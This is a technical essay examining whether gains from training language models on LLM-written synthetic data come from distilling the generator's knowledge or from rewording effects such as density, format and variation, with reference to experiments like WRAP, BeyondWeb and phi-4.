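# Whether gains from LLM-written training data come from distilling the model that wrote it, and how to test for it

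## What counts as distillation when a model trains on another model's text

Synthetic training data is text that one language model, the generator, writes and another, the student, trains on. Developers usually give the generator a human-written document, the source text, and ask for the same content in another form, such as cleaner prose or a list of questions with answers. They can also give it only a topic and let it write from memory. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI team, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using rewritten text or gaining from it. One 8-billion-parameter student that DatologyAI trained with its rewritten web text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match what a model of the same design reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web collection.

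Researchers disagree about why training on LLM-written text improves a model. The generator may pass on some of its own knowledge or abilities, in which case the student can gain only while there is a more capable model to learn from. Or the rewriting may make the source material easier to learn. A small, cheap generator would then be enough, and even the developers of the strongest models could benefit.

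A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually follows gets more probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual stages of training. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a huge general corpus, often trillions of tokens, which may take months for a large commercial model. Fine-tuning adapts the result to a task with a small dataset, typically in minutes to hours. Continued pretraining, which falls between the two, keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but starts from a finished model and trains it on new documents. Developers use synthetic text at all of these stages.

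### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

The term distillation is older than the practice. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it for a way of compressing a large network, or a whole group of networks, into a small one. A classifier turns its internal scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

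The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. A good classifier is nearly certain of most answers. It may give a handwritten 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio between those tiny numbers shows which digits this 2 resembles, but it has almost no effect on training at $T=1$ and a larger effect at higher temperatures.

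The student then trains on a weighted sum of two losses. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label, the sum is

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big[-\sum_i q_i(T)\log p_i(T)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\big[-\log p_y(1)\big]$$

The first term trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, and the second trains it to give the right answer. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the first term's gradients, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and his co-authors generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the second term.

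"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that on a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. When it was trained this way on images with every 3 removed, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a correction to a single parameter. Its information about 3s came from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits, which makes this an unusually pure case of distillation.

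Text from a generator usually arrives without any probabilities attached. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, supplied the link between the two settings while working on machine translation. They first applied the older method word by word. Then they asked the student to match the teacher's distribution over entire translations $t$ of a sentence $s$:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t q(t\mid s)\log p(t\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim q}\big[-\log p(t\mid s)\big]$$

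The sum runs over every possible sentence, so nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable translation, which they approximated by beam search, a procedure that keeps a few of the best partial translations at each step. They also mention drawing samples from the teacher, as the right-hand side of the formula suggests. Either way, the student trains on sentences the teacher wrote, with the ordinary loss. The beam-search method worked even though the top German–English translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and translated almost as well.

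In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes two current meanings of "distillation". Technically, it means Hinton's method of training one model to match another's full output distributions, and colloquially, it means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Knowing that a method fits either definition doesn't establish where a gain came from.

### What the loss can and cannot show

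The technical meaning stretches further than it first appears to. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a generator, with its prompt and its source documents, produces the text $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the student's probability for the same text. Lambert starts from the student's expected loss and adds and subtracts $\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)] = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

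$H(q)$ is the entropy of the generator's text, meaning how unpredictable it is even to a perfect predictor. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the generator's and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can only shrink the divergence, which moves the student towards the generator.

Suppose a web page gives Bergen as the birthplace of Ilse Maren, an invented bridge engineer. A generator turns the page into questions and answers. When the question is where she was born, it answers Bergen nine times in ten and mistakenly answers Oslo once in ten. The entropy of that answer is 0.47 bits. A student that gives each city a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are its divergence from the generator. With enough training, the divergence vanishes and the student also answers Oslo one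 time in ten.

In this formal sense, all training on generated text imitates the generator, but the same identity holds for any source of text. If $q$ is the distribution of human-written web pages, ordinary pretraining is imitation of the web. The identity would also hold for a program that copied each page word for word, even though what the student learned would come from the pages rather than the program. When a generator rewrites documents, $q$ reflects both what the documents contain and what the generator adds, and the loss does not separate the two.

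Here, distillation means the part of the student's gain that would disappear if the generator knew nothing beyond the source text. No experiment can create this condition exactly, because a model with no other knowledge could not read the text. Experimenters have to approximate it, for instance by using a weak model or a copy of the student as the generator.

### Facts, skills and habits

Suppose we have two question-and-answer rewrites of the Maren page. The first covers where she was born and what she designed, with answers taken from the page. The second adds the question "When did the Halsund bridge open?" with the answer 1971, which isn't on the page. If 1971 is right, the generator most likely learned it in its own training, and a student that later gives the date has gained a fact by distillation. If the student learns that Maren was born in Bergen, that fact comes from the page, whichever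 model wrote the rewrite.

Skills are harder to classify. A generator might write a question about how old Maren was when she joined the road office, and answer it by subtracting 1931 from 1962. The source text contains both dates but not the working. A student trained on thousands of such answers may get better at working with dates in general, including for people no rewrite mentions. The remaining candidate is the generator's habits, such as how long its answers are, whether they restate the question, and how readily they hedge. Habits can raise a test score without adding knowledge if the test rewards that style of answering, and some are unwelcome.

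Generators add material that is not in their source. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had Llama, Meta's open model, write biographies of invented people from profiles listing six attributes each. In one biography, Llama described the subject as a "renowned" social media strategist, an avid reader and a lover of travel, none of which is among the six attributes. The person does not exist, so these additions cannot be knowledge. A rewrite that goes beyond its source is therefore not by itself evidence that anything useful passed to the student.

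*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) measured how common the problem is and how much harm it does. An open model with 1 billion parameters rewrote 1,000 web documents as questions and answers. A second model judged only 34.8% of the rewrites faithful, meaning that the question was on topic and the answer was correct according to the source. Reinforcement learning with a reward for faithfulness raised the figure to 96.1%, while reinforcement learning without that reward raised it to 55.0%.

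They also trained 400-million-parameter students from scratch on 0.8 billion tokens of web text plus the rewrites. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 46.8% when the student trained on repeated web text alone, 48.5% with rewrites from a generator trained without the faithfulness reward, and 50.3% with the full method. So the material this generator added seems to have hurt accuracy on balance, and the gain was largest when the rewrites stayed faithful to the source text. But the generator was weak, and its unsupported answers were probably often wrong. A much stronger model would get more of its additions right. The setup also had help from a far more capable model than the student, because the faithfulness judge was trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

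### Explanations that need no knowledgeable generator

Several rival explanations could produce a gain even if the generator contributed no fact, skill or habit of its own.

The simplest is density. Web pages are full of menus, cookie notices and padding. If a rewrite states Maren's birthplace, training and bridge in 40 tokens instead of the page's 400, a student trained on a fixed number of tokens is exposed to more facts. The DatologyAI team poses the question in nearly these terms, and tests it by comparing summaries of web pages with text that a larger model wrote from memory.

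The evidence is cleanest for varied wording, because no language model wrote the training text in the main experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li created 100,000 fictional people and wrote each one's biography by filling in sentence templates, about 50 for each kind of sentence. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Their companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), reports that models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five with different wording and shuffled sentences. Training longer on the single biographies did not help, and neither did using a larger model.

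Their probes of the models' internal activations suggest why. After training on varied text, the probes could read a person's attributes almost directly from the tokens of the name. After training on one fixed text, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, where a question that starts from the name does not retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models that do such rewriting "do not need to possess the knowledge themselves", and they report that even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helps. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same biographies and also treats variation in the text as a condition for learning facts instead of memorizing strings. These results show that a large gain is possible with no teacher, but they cover only small models recalling simple facts about invented people. They do not show how much of the gain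 from rewriting real web pages comes from such variation.

Format is a third candidate. Most benchmarks consist of questions, but DatologyAI estimates that only 2.7% of web text is conversational. A student that has read the Maren page as questions and answers has practised the format of the test. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept a single biography per person but mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining. Accuracy on questions about the other half rose to 86.6%. They liken this to studying to pass the test, since the model learned from the questions first and only then connected them with the biographies. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) similarly relates rewriting web text as questions and answers to the practice of putting instruction-style data into pretraining. Whether this counts as a real gain depends on what the student is for. A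 chatbot that can produce a fact when asked is better than one that can only recite the page. But the developer chooses the format in the prompt, so a gain from format is weak evidence about the generator's knowledge.

Rewriting also reduces how often the student sees the same text. When text is scarce, the alternative is to repeat the same pages, which soon stops helping. In Yu and Xiong's experiment, students that repeated 0.8 billion tokens of web text stopped improving after 10.9 billion tokens of training, or about 14 passes, while students given fresh rewrites kept improving up to 48 billion. Yu and Xiong estimate that the rewrites were worth 5.2 times as much unique human text as plain repetition was. A comparison with a student that saw each page only once would not measure this effect, so experimenters need a baseline that repeats the source text.

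In earlier research on machine translation, Kim and Rush thought a teacher's output helps because it is simpler than human translation and so easier for a student with little capacity to learn. Gordon and Duh (2019), in *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by training small students on the human translations and the teacher's together. If capacity were the problem, this more varied mixture should have been harder to learn. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, students scored 25.9 when trained on human translations, 27.1 on the teacher's and 27.3 on both.

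Gordon and Duh suggest that the extra translations act as regularization, steering training towards solutions that generalize. They then repeated the test with a larger student, the same size as its teacher. It scored 31.8 when trained on human translations alone, 30.4 on the teacher's translations alone, and 32.5 on both. The teacher's translations therefore helped a student that was no smaller than the teacher, but only as a supplement to the human ones. Gordon and Duh ran few trials, used networks that are tiny by present standards, and expected that results might change with other architectures.

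The last rival explanation is filtering. Someone chooses which pages to rewrite, the generator leaves out what looks like junk, and the developer may discard bad outputs. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* likens rewriting into high-quality prose to aggressive data filtering. Filtering may well explain part of DatologyAI's advantage over RedPajama, since DatologyAI's rewrites started from a high-quality selection of a different web corpus. Of the rival explanations, filtering is the least clearly distinct from distillation, because if a strong model selects the data, the student learns from that model's judgement even when every rewrite stays faithful to its source page.

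### Whether a generator can add to its own training data

One argument seems to settle part of the question without any experiment. Let $W$ be something in the world, such as the year the Halsund bridge opened, and let $X$ be the student's training text. Let $Y$ be anything that a process computes from $X$, with random choices allowed. The data processing inequality of information theory then states that

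$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A generator that has trained only on $X$ is such a process. If the opening date is nowhere in $X$ and nothing there bears on it, the generator's text cannot reveal it except by luck. On this view synthetic data from such a generator adds nothing, and any real gain must come from a generator that has trained on something else.

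Practical evidence supports a modest version of this. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) finds that classic distillation helps less as data become more plentiful. Its explanation is that a student trained directly on the same dataset as its teacher can recover much of the teacher's knowledge.

The inequality is true, but it concerns the information that a text contains, and a real learner extracts only some of that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the point with encrypted messages. An intercepted message in cipher contains exactly what the plain text contains, because unlimited computation would recover it. To a reader with limited means it is worth close to nothing until somebody decrypts it. Their measure replaces the ideal predictor with the best one from a restricted family $\mathcal{V}$:

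$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the thing to predict, and $\varnothing$ means the predictor has no message. Usable information is how much the best achievable loss drops when the predictor sees $X$. Decrypting a message raises its usable information, so computation can create information by this measure.

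Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same thought to training data. They consider all programs that can model the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

The length of that program, $|P^{*}|$, is the epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract from the data. The other term is what still looks random to the learner. To show that computation can create structure, they trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. The three rules they compared are equally simple, and each fully determines the outcome. One produced patterns that the models learned almost at once. Another produced what looked like pure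 noise, and the models learned nothing from it. With the third, rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure.

Applied to the Maren page, this reply means that a rewrite can leave the information unchanged and still make it easier for a model to learn. The template biographies fit this well, since accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% even though every biography of a person held the same six facts. However, extending the argument from automata to rewritten web pages is an inference. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires and does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task.

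They also show that a student can learn to do things the generator does not do, even though the identity for the loss implies that the best possible student exactly matches the distribution of its training text. In one of their experiments, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model the table with some columns missing. The model had to learn to infer the missing entries from the sequence, which the program never had to do because it could look them up. Rewriting creates a similar difference. The generator can copy "Bergen" from the Maren page even if it had no prior information about her, but the student sees only the question, so it has to store where she was born to predict the answer.

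The inequality does exclude the opening date, but only for a generator that has seen nothing beyond the student's own data. Few generators meet that condition. Yu and Xiong's, for example, went through its own pretraining and instruction tuning before it rewrote any pages. Even where the data are the same, the generator may be larger than the student or have trained for longer, and so may have learned skills that the student could not learn with its own computing budget. If the generator's rewrites pass those skills on, the gain is distillation, even though the rewrites add no new facts.

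## Summaries of web pages compared with textbooks a larger model wrote

A generator's own knowledge should matter most when it writes from memory and least when it rewords someone else's page. DatologyAI, which sells data curation to model developers, tested this contrast in August 2025 by training one student model on summaries of web pages and another on textbooks written by a larger model. The two students performed almost equally well, and the company concluded that synthetic data is "not just knowledge distillation".

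TinyStories, a 2023 collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, was enough to teach very small models coherent English. Microsoft's early Phi models trained on a mixture of synthetic textbooks and web pages, and *BeyondWeb* reports that they outperformed models up to ten times their size. Microsoft disclosed little about how it made the textbooks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, then released an open counterpart, Cosmopedia, which contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

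Generators rarely write text from memory alone. Hugging Face built Cosmopedia's prompts from web pages and varied the seed data, format and intended audience to cover many topics with few duplicates. Mixtral therefore had some web material to work from, though most of each textbook had to come from its memory. This approach requires a generator with broad knowledge, which is expensive, and it passes on the generator's errors. Rephrasing was first developed to avoid both problems.

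### Rephrasing the web with a 7-billion-parameter model

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP) in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral-7B rewrite passages from C4, a noisy collection of web pages, and limited each passage to 300 tokens because rewrites of longer ones tended to lose information. Each prompt asked for one of four styles: language a toddler would follow, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. They then trained student models with 128 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of C4 and rephrased text.

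The largest student averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding after training on 85 billion tokens of C4 and their rephrasings. It scored 47.4% with the same C4 tokens alone and 47.3% with twice as much C4. Maini and colleagues report that the rephrasings cut training compute by about a factor of three. They also report lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on 21 kinds of text outside C4. They give this improvement as more than 10% on average in the abstract and about 50% in the body of the paper.

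They attribute the gains to style and quality, since the rephrasings resemble the tests more closely than web pages do and are cleaner. On this account the generator only improves the presentation, and synthetic data "can not impart 'new knowledge'". One comparison supports the point about style. When Mistral-7B rewrote 35 billion tokens of C4 as questions and answers, the student averaged 48.4% on the general tests, compared with 46.7% when Mistral-7B rewrote the same text in the style of Wikipedia.

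The experiment could not establish the rest of the explanation, because Mistral-7B had 5 to 55 times as many parameters as the students. The claim about knowledge also fits poorly with some of the results. On five tests of specialized knowledge, the gain over the same amount of C4 was 2.4 points, slightly more than on the general tests. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose from 34.1% to 44.0% when the student trained on rephrasings alone. That increase accounts for about three fifths of this student's total gain across the eight general tests. Maini and colleagues suggest that the generator was correcting misconceptions as it rephrased, which would make that part of the gain distillation.

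Maini and colleagues looked for leakage of knowledge from generator to student. They compared 1,000 rephrasings with their sources using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Rephrasings were closer to their sources than random pages, or the two halves of one page, were to each other. They inferred that the rephrasings add no information, but the measure is too coarse to show this. If a rewrite of the Maren page added the opening date of her bridge, the similarity score would barely change. They also removed outliers before plotting the scores, and any rephrasings that strayed far from their sources would be among those outliers.

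Replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random, which needs no language model, left students with much higher perplexity than rephrasing did. So the rewriting has to be competent, but a competent generator may also add its own knowledge to the text. The weakest generator tested, a fine-tuned T5-base, still helped, but it had learned to paraphrase from the outputs of a 13-billion-parameter model, so its text also depended on a larger model.

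### DatologyAI's comparison

*BeyondWeb* tests the density explanation. A model that writes a textbook chapter on the laws of motion condenses what it has read on the subject, but any decent model can condense a page in its prompt. If summaries help as much as textbooks do, there is less need to explain the gains by what the generator knows.

Each student had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were web text that DatologyAI had selected for quality from RedPajama, and the other half varied by student. For the baseline student, the other half repeated the same web text. The accuracies are averages over 14 benchmarks, each run once without examples in the prompt and once with five.

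| Second half of the training text | Generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same web text again | None | 45.5% |
| Summaries of web text | An 8-billion-parameter model | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 47.1% |
| BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own recipe | Not named | 50.4% |

The caption of the figure plotting these results gives 46.8% for both summaries and Cosmopedia, so the gap may be zero rather than 0.4 points. DatologyAI gives no margin of error for it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, repeated similar training runs with different random seeds and found variation of 0.16 to 0.49 points either way on their own set of benchmarks. By that standard, summaries and Cosmopedia are roughly tied whichever gap is correct, and summaries' 1.2-point lead over repetition is probably real.

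*BeyondWeb* concludes that most of Cosmopedia's benefit probably comes from density, because simple summaries provide most of the same benefit. It also concludes that synthetic data must offer more than distillation, because its own data beats both Cosmopedia and the summaries by more than 3 points.

The second lesson is hard to interpret partly because DatologyAI uses "distillation" in two senses. It first asks whether the gains come from a teacher's knowledge, but when it reports the results, it counts the summaries themselves as "simple distillation strategies". "Beyond basic distillation" then means beyond summarizing. The 3.7-point gap between BeyondWeb and the summaries shows that rewriting can help a student model more than condensing alone, but it doesn't show whether the extra gain came from the generator's knowledge.

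The first lesson holds only if summaries carry little of the summarizer's knowledge, and that model was much more capable than the student. The full paper, *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), reports an average of 61.2% on general benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that DatologyAI used in its other experiments. No student in the table scored much above 50%. A summarizer draws on its training to judge what matters on a page, and it may also use that training to leave out what looks wrong or supply what the writer took for granted. Even so, the entire gain from summaries was 1.2 points, so little of the summarizer's knowledge can have reached the student this way, unless the summaries also did some harm that hid a larger benefit.

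The 1.2 points may not measure density alone. By default, DatologyAI's rewrites all start from the same 10 billion tokens of web text. If the summaries were shorter than their pages, one summary of each page could not fill another 10 billion tokens, so the company must have repeated summaries, sampled several for each page or summarized additional pages. Several summaries of one page add varied wording, and additional pages add facts. If the summaries were as long as their pages, they were no denser.

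A more basic weakness of the comparison with Cosmopedia is that the two students differ in almost everything about the synthetic half of their data. Cosmopedia has its own topics and web seeds, and its textbooks and stories have different formats from summaries. Mixtral may have added useful knowledge while the narrow range of styles hurt the student, and the two effects could have cancelled out. It is also unclear how large the difference between the two generators was, because although Mixtral is the larger model, DatologyAI gives no benchmark score for it.

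### Comparisons that hold more fixed

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* removes one of these differences by using the same generator, an early Mistral-7B, to write both rephrasings and textbooks, starting from the same web crawl. The generator received a whole document for each rephrasing but only keywords or an outline for each textbook. If the generator's knowledge were the main source of benefit, the textbooks should have done better, since they contain more of it.

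Students trained only on textbooks had notably higher loss on held-out text than students trained on ordinary web pages, while students trained only on rephrasings did about as well as those trained on web pages. With a mix of one third rephrasings and two thirds web text, students reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at large data budgets. With one third textbooks, a student with 1 billion parameters did better than one trained on web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens, and with two thirds textbooks it still did worse.

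These results are evidence against the idea that a 7-billion-parameter generator helps mainly by adding its own knowledge to the training data. However, training on text in an unusual style raises loss on general text, and textbooks differ more from ordinary writing than rephrased web pages do. The textbooks might compare better if the trained models were tested on exam questions, or if a generator with more knowledge wrote them.

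Niklaus and colleagues reran two of DatologyAI's prompts with open models and data. They used Gemma 3 1B, which is slightly smaller than their 1.2-billion-parameter students, to rewrite pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. Each student trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewrites and half original pages. The student averaged 11.82 over 12 benchmarks with the web text alone and 13.01 with summaries, though all scores were low. So a generator of about the student's size is enough to make summaries useful. There was still some capability gap, because Gemma had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned, while the students were trained from scratch.

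The other prompt asked the generator to continue each page in the same style, and the student trained with these continuations scored 13.73. The density hypothesis does not easily explain why continuations helped more than summaries, since a continuation condenses nothing and consists entirely of material that the page lacks. A student trained only on Cosmopedia scored 10.33, lower than with web pages alone, but comparing this score with the one for summaries is unfair to Cosmopedia because this student had no web text mixed in. Prompts that changed the format more raised the score further. For example, the student scored 15.31 with mathematical word problems from the same small generator.

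### The recipe that won

The best result in DatologyAI's table is the hardest to interpret. *BeyondWeb* describes the recipe in general terms. The recipe turns pages into questions and answers, makes the tone more instructional, restructures content to make it denser, and combines many styles. DatologyAI does not publish the prompts or name the generator, so outsiders cannot check whether a more capable model explains part of the 3.7 points.

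The two students may also have learned from different source text. DatologyAI rewrote pages from another web collection, DCLM, for its headline results, but used RedPajama by default in its smaller experiments. The student that scored 50.4% appears among the smaller experiments, but DatologyAI does not say which collection its rewrites came from. If they came from DCLM, that student had seen different facts from the student trained on summaries.

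DatologyAI sells a data curation platform, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize that good synthetic data is difficult to make and worth paying for. The web version of *BeyondWeb* includes an invitation for companies to get in touch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix for which DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, using approaches that build on BeyondWeb. This is good evidence that the recipe is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence about why it works.

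*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* also reports a result that is more informative than the comparison with the unpublished recipe. With a different rephrasing prompt, Llama-3.1-8B produced text that took the student to 49.2%. If the same model wrote the summaries, which seems likely, changing the prompt alone raised the score by 2.5 points. The company also found that scores varied little between generator families or between generators of 3 and 8 billion parameters. These results make it plausible that much of BeyondWeb's advantage comes from its prompts. The inference isn't certain, because a prompt also affects how much of its own knowledge a generator uses. A request for questions with explained answers lets the generator add more of that knowledge than a request for a summary does.

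### Continuing half of a paragraph

A second experiment in *BeyondWeb* tests whether generated text can replace real text when real text runs out. DatologyAI started with 20 billion tokens of web pages, cut every paragraph at the sentence boundary nearest its middle and kept only the second half, about 10 billion tokens. One student trained on these half-paragraphs twice. Another trained on the half-paragraphs plus 10 billion tokens that Llama-3.1-8B wrote by continuing them in the same style. A third trained on all 20 billion tokens of real text.

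The prompts used the second half of each paragraph so that Llama-3.1-8B would have to continue from where the paragraph ends. The model was trained on a large part of the web and may well have seen these pages. Given the first half, it might reproduce the real second half from memory, and the "synthetic" student would then be training on the missing human text. The caption of the diagram that explains the design contradicts the main text by describing continuations of first halves, which would defeat the purpose. The main text is probably correct, since it gives the reason for using second halves.

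Repetition gave 45.5%, continuation gave 46.2%, and the full set of real text also gave 46.2%. At face value, text generated by Llama-3.1-8B was as useful as an equal amount of text written by people. DatologyAI points out that this comparison is confounded because the generator was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. A continuation of a paragraph about the Halsund bridge might supply the year it opened. It might also give the wrong year, or add only harmless generalities, which would still keep the student from training on the same words again. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

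The experiment also had little ability to detect an effect. Ten billion extra tokens of real text raised scores by only 0.7 points, which suggests that additional web knowledge does little for benchmark performance when the student is this small. BeyondWeb's lead over repetition was seven times as large, and a comparable quantity of miscellaneous facts from a generator seems unlikely to explain it. But a model that turns a page into exam questions may add the specific knowledge and reasoning that exams test, and a token of that could improve scores much more than an average token from the web.

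DatologyAI calls the student trained on all the real text an "upper bound" and presents BeyondWeb's higher score as proof that synthetic data can exceed the limits of real data. The bound applies only to this real text in its original form. A better selection of human writing could also exceed it, and so could the same pages reworked by a more capable model.

### When a student outscores its teacher

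In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) argue instead that their methods "go beyond distillation". They cite as evidence that phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, surpasses its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions, whereas they say earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which introduces a synthetic corpus of science and mathematics, still cites phi-4 to show that student models can surpass their teachers.

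The scores look sound. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, phi-4 scored 56.1% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. The version used has 198 questions, so phi-4 led by about 11 questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, phi-4 scored 80.4% and GPT-4o scored 74.6%. Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its training data, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

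GPT-4o was ahead on the other 11 benchmarks in the same comparison. The gap was widest on SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts, where GPT-4o scored 39.4 and phi-4 scored 3.0. Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, which lowers its score a little. But phi-4 probably scored low mainly because it is a small model trained mostly on reasoning material and never learned the facts.

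An experiment in the same report supports this. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model whose training data also included web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test, and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When direct rewrites of web pages replaced half of the synthetic text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points and the advantage in programming remained. The student seems to have learned many of its facts from the web pages and its skills from either kind of text.

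Where phi-4 beats its teacher, GPT-4o, it must have learned from something other than a plain copy of GPT-4o's answers, because a perfect copy would get the same score. The report describes several candidates. Microsoft collected tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions, and found human-written questions much more effective than synthetic ones. It also ran generated programs against tests and replaced unreliable human solutions with generated ones chosen by majority vote.

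Majority voting shows why a student can surpass its teacher while learning nothing from anyone else. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer to a question with probability $p$ and makes the same wrong answer the rest of the time. If it answers $n$ times independently, with $n$ odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $n = 11$, the majority answer is correct with probability about 0.75. A student trained on the majority answers to many such questions can learn to be right three times in four, although its teacher is right only three times in five on a single attempt. The student imitates filtered text that is more accurate than the teacher's typical output, but every correct answer still came from the teacher. The method fails on questions where $p$ is below one half, because voting then makes the common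 mistake even more frequent.

Phi-4 scored 47.3% on GPQA after ordinary fine-tuning, below GPT-4o. It overtook GPT-4o during preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable. Abdin and colleagues used two rounds. In the first, they sampled many completions and checked them against known answers to find single tokens at which a solution's chance of success changes sharply. In the second, they used about 850,000 pairs of responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4, with GPT-4o judging which response was better.

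The first round alone raised the score to 53.6%, and the second alone to 52.4%. Known answers can explain the first improvement without much help from the teacher. In the second round, GPT-4o judged the responses and wrote many of them. It may be better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. If so, phi-4 surpassed its teacher by learning from GPT-4o's judgement, which is still distillation. On MATH, phi-4 already scored higher than GPT-4o before either round, at 77.1%, so other signals must have mattered there.

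A student can also beat a much stronger model because it was trained on information the stronger model lacks. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a student learned a small library of documents from text that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about them. It then outscored GPT-4-Turbo on closed-book questions about the documents, likely because it had been trained on their contents.

Comparing a student's score with its teacher's does not show how much of the student's gain came from distillation. A student might gain 40 points from its teacher and 5 more from checked answers, and finish 5 points ahead of the teacher even though most of its gain was distilled. Another might gain nothing from the teacher's knowledge and still finish behind it, because it is small or was trained only briefly. Measuring distillation in phi-4 would require a version trained on the same human-written problems and pages,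 but without GPT-4o's knowledge in the rewrites, the answers or the judging. The experiments in Microsoft's phi-4 report vary the proportions of synthetic and web text, but every mixture contains some synthetic text.

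## Varying the size and family of the model that rewrites the data

Another test for distillation is to give the same pages and the same prompt to a series of generators, from weak to strong, and train identical student models on each generator's output. If the students' gains come mainly from the generator's knowledge, generators with more knowledge should produce larger gains.

Let $\Delta(g)$ be how much more a student gains from generator $g$'s rewrites than from the source text alone. It has two parts:

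$$\Delta(g) = R(g) + K(g)$$

$R(g)$ is the benefit of having generator $g$ reword the material, and $K(g)$ is the benefit of distilling $g$. Replacing a weak generator with a strong one may change both. A stronger generator misreads fewer pages and follows the prompt more closely, so $R$ can rise without any distillation. It may also write more uniform text, which would lower $R$ and could hide a rise in $K$. If scores stay flat as the generator gets larger, the simplest explanation is that the larger generators' extra knowledge didn't help the student, though knowledge that all the generators share may still have helped.

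### A hundredfold range of generators

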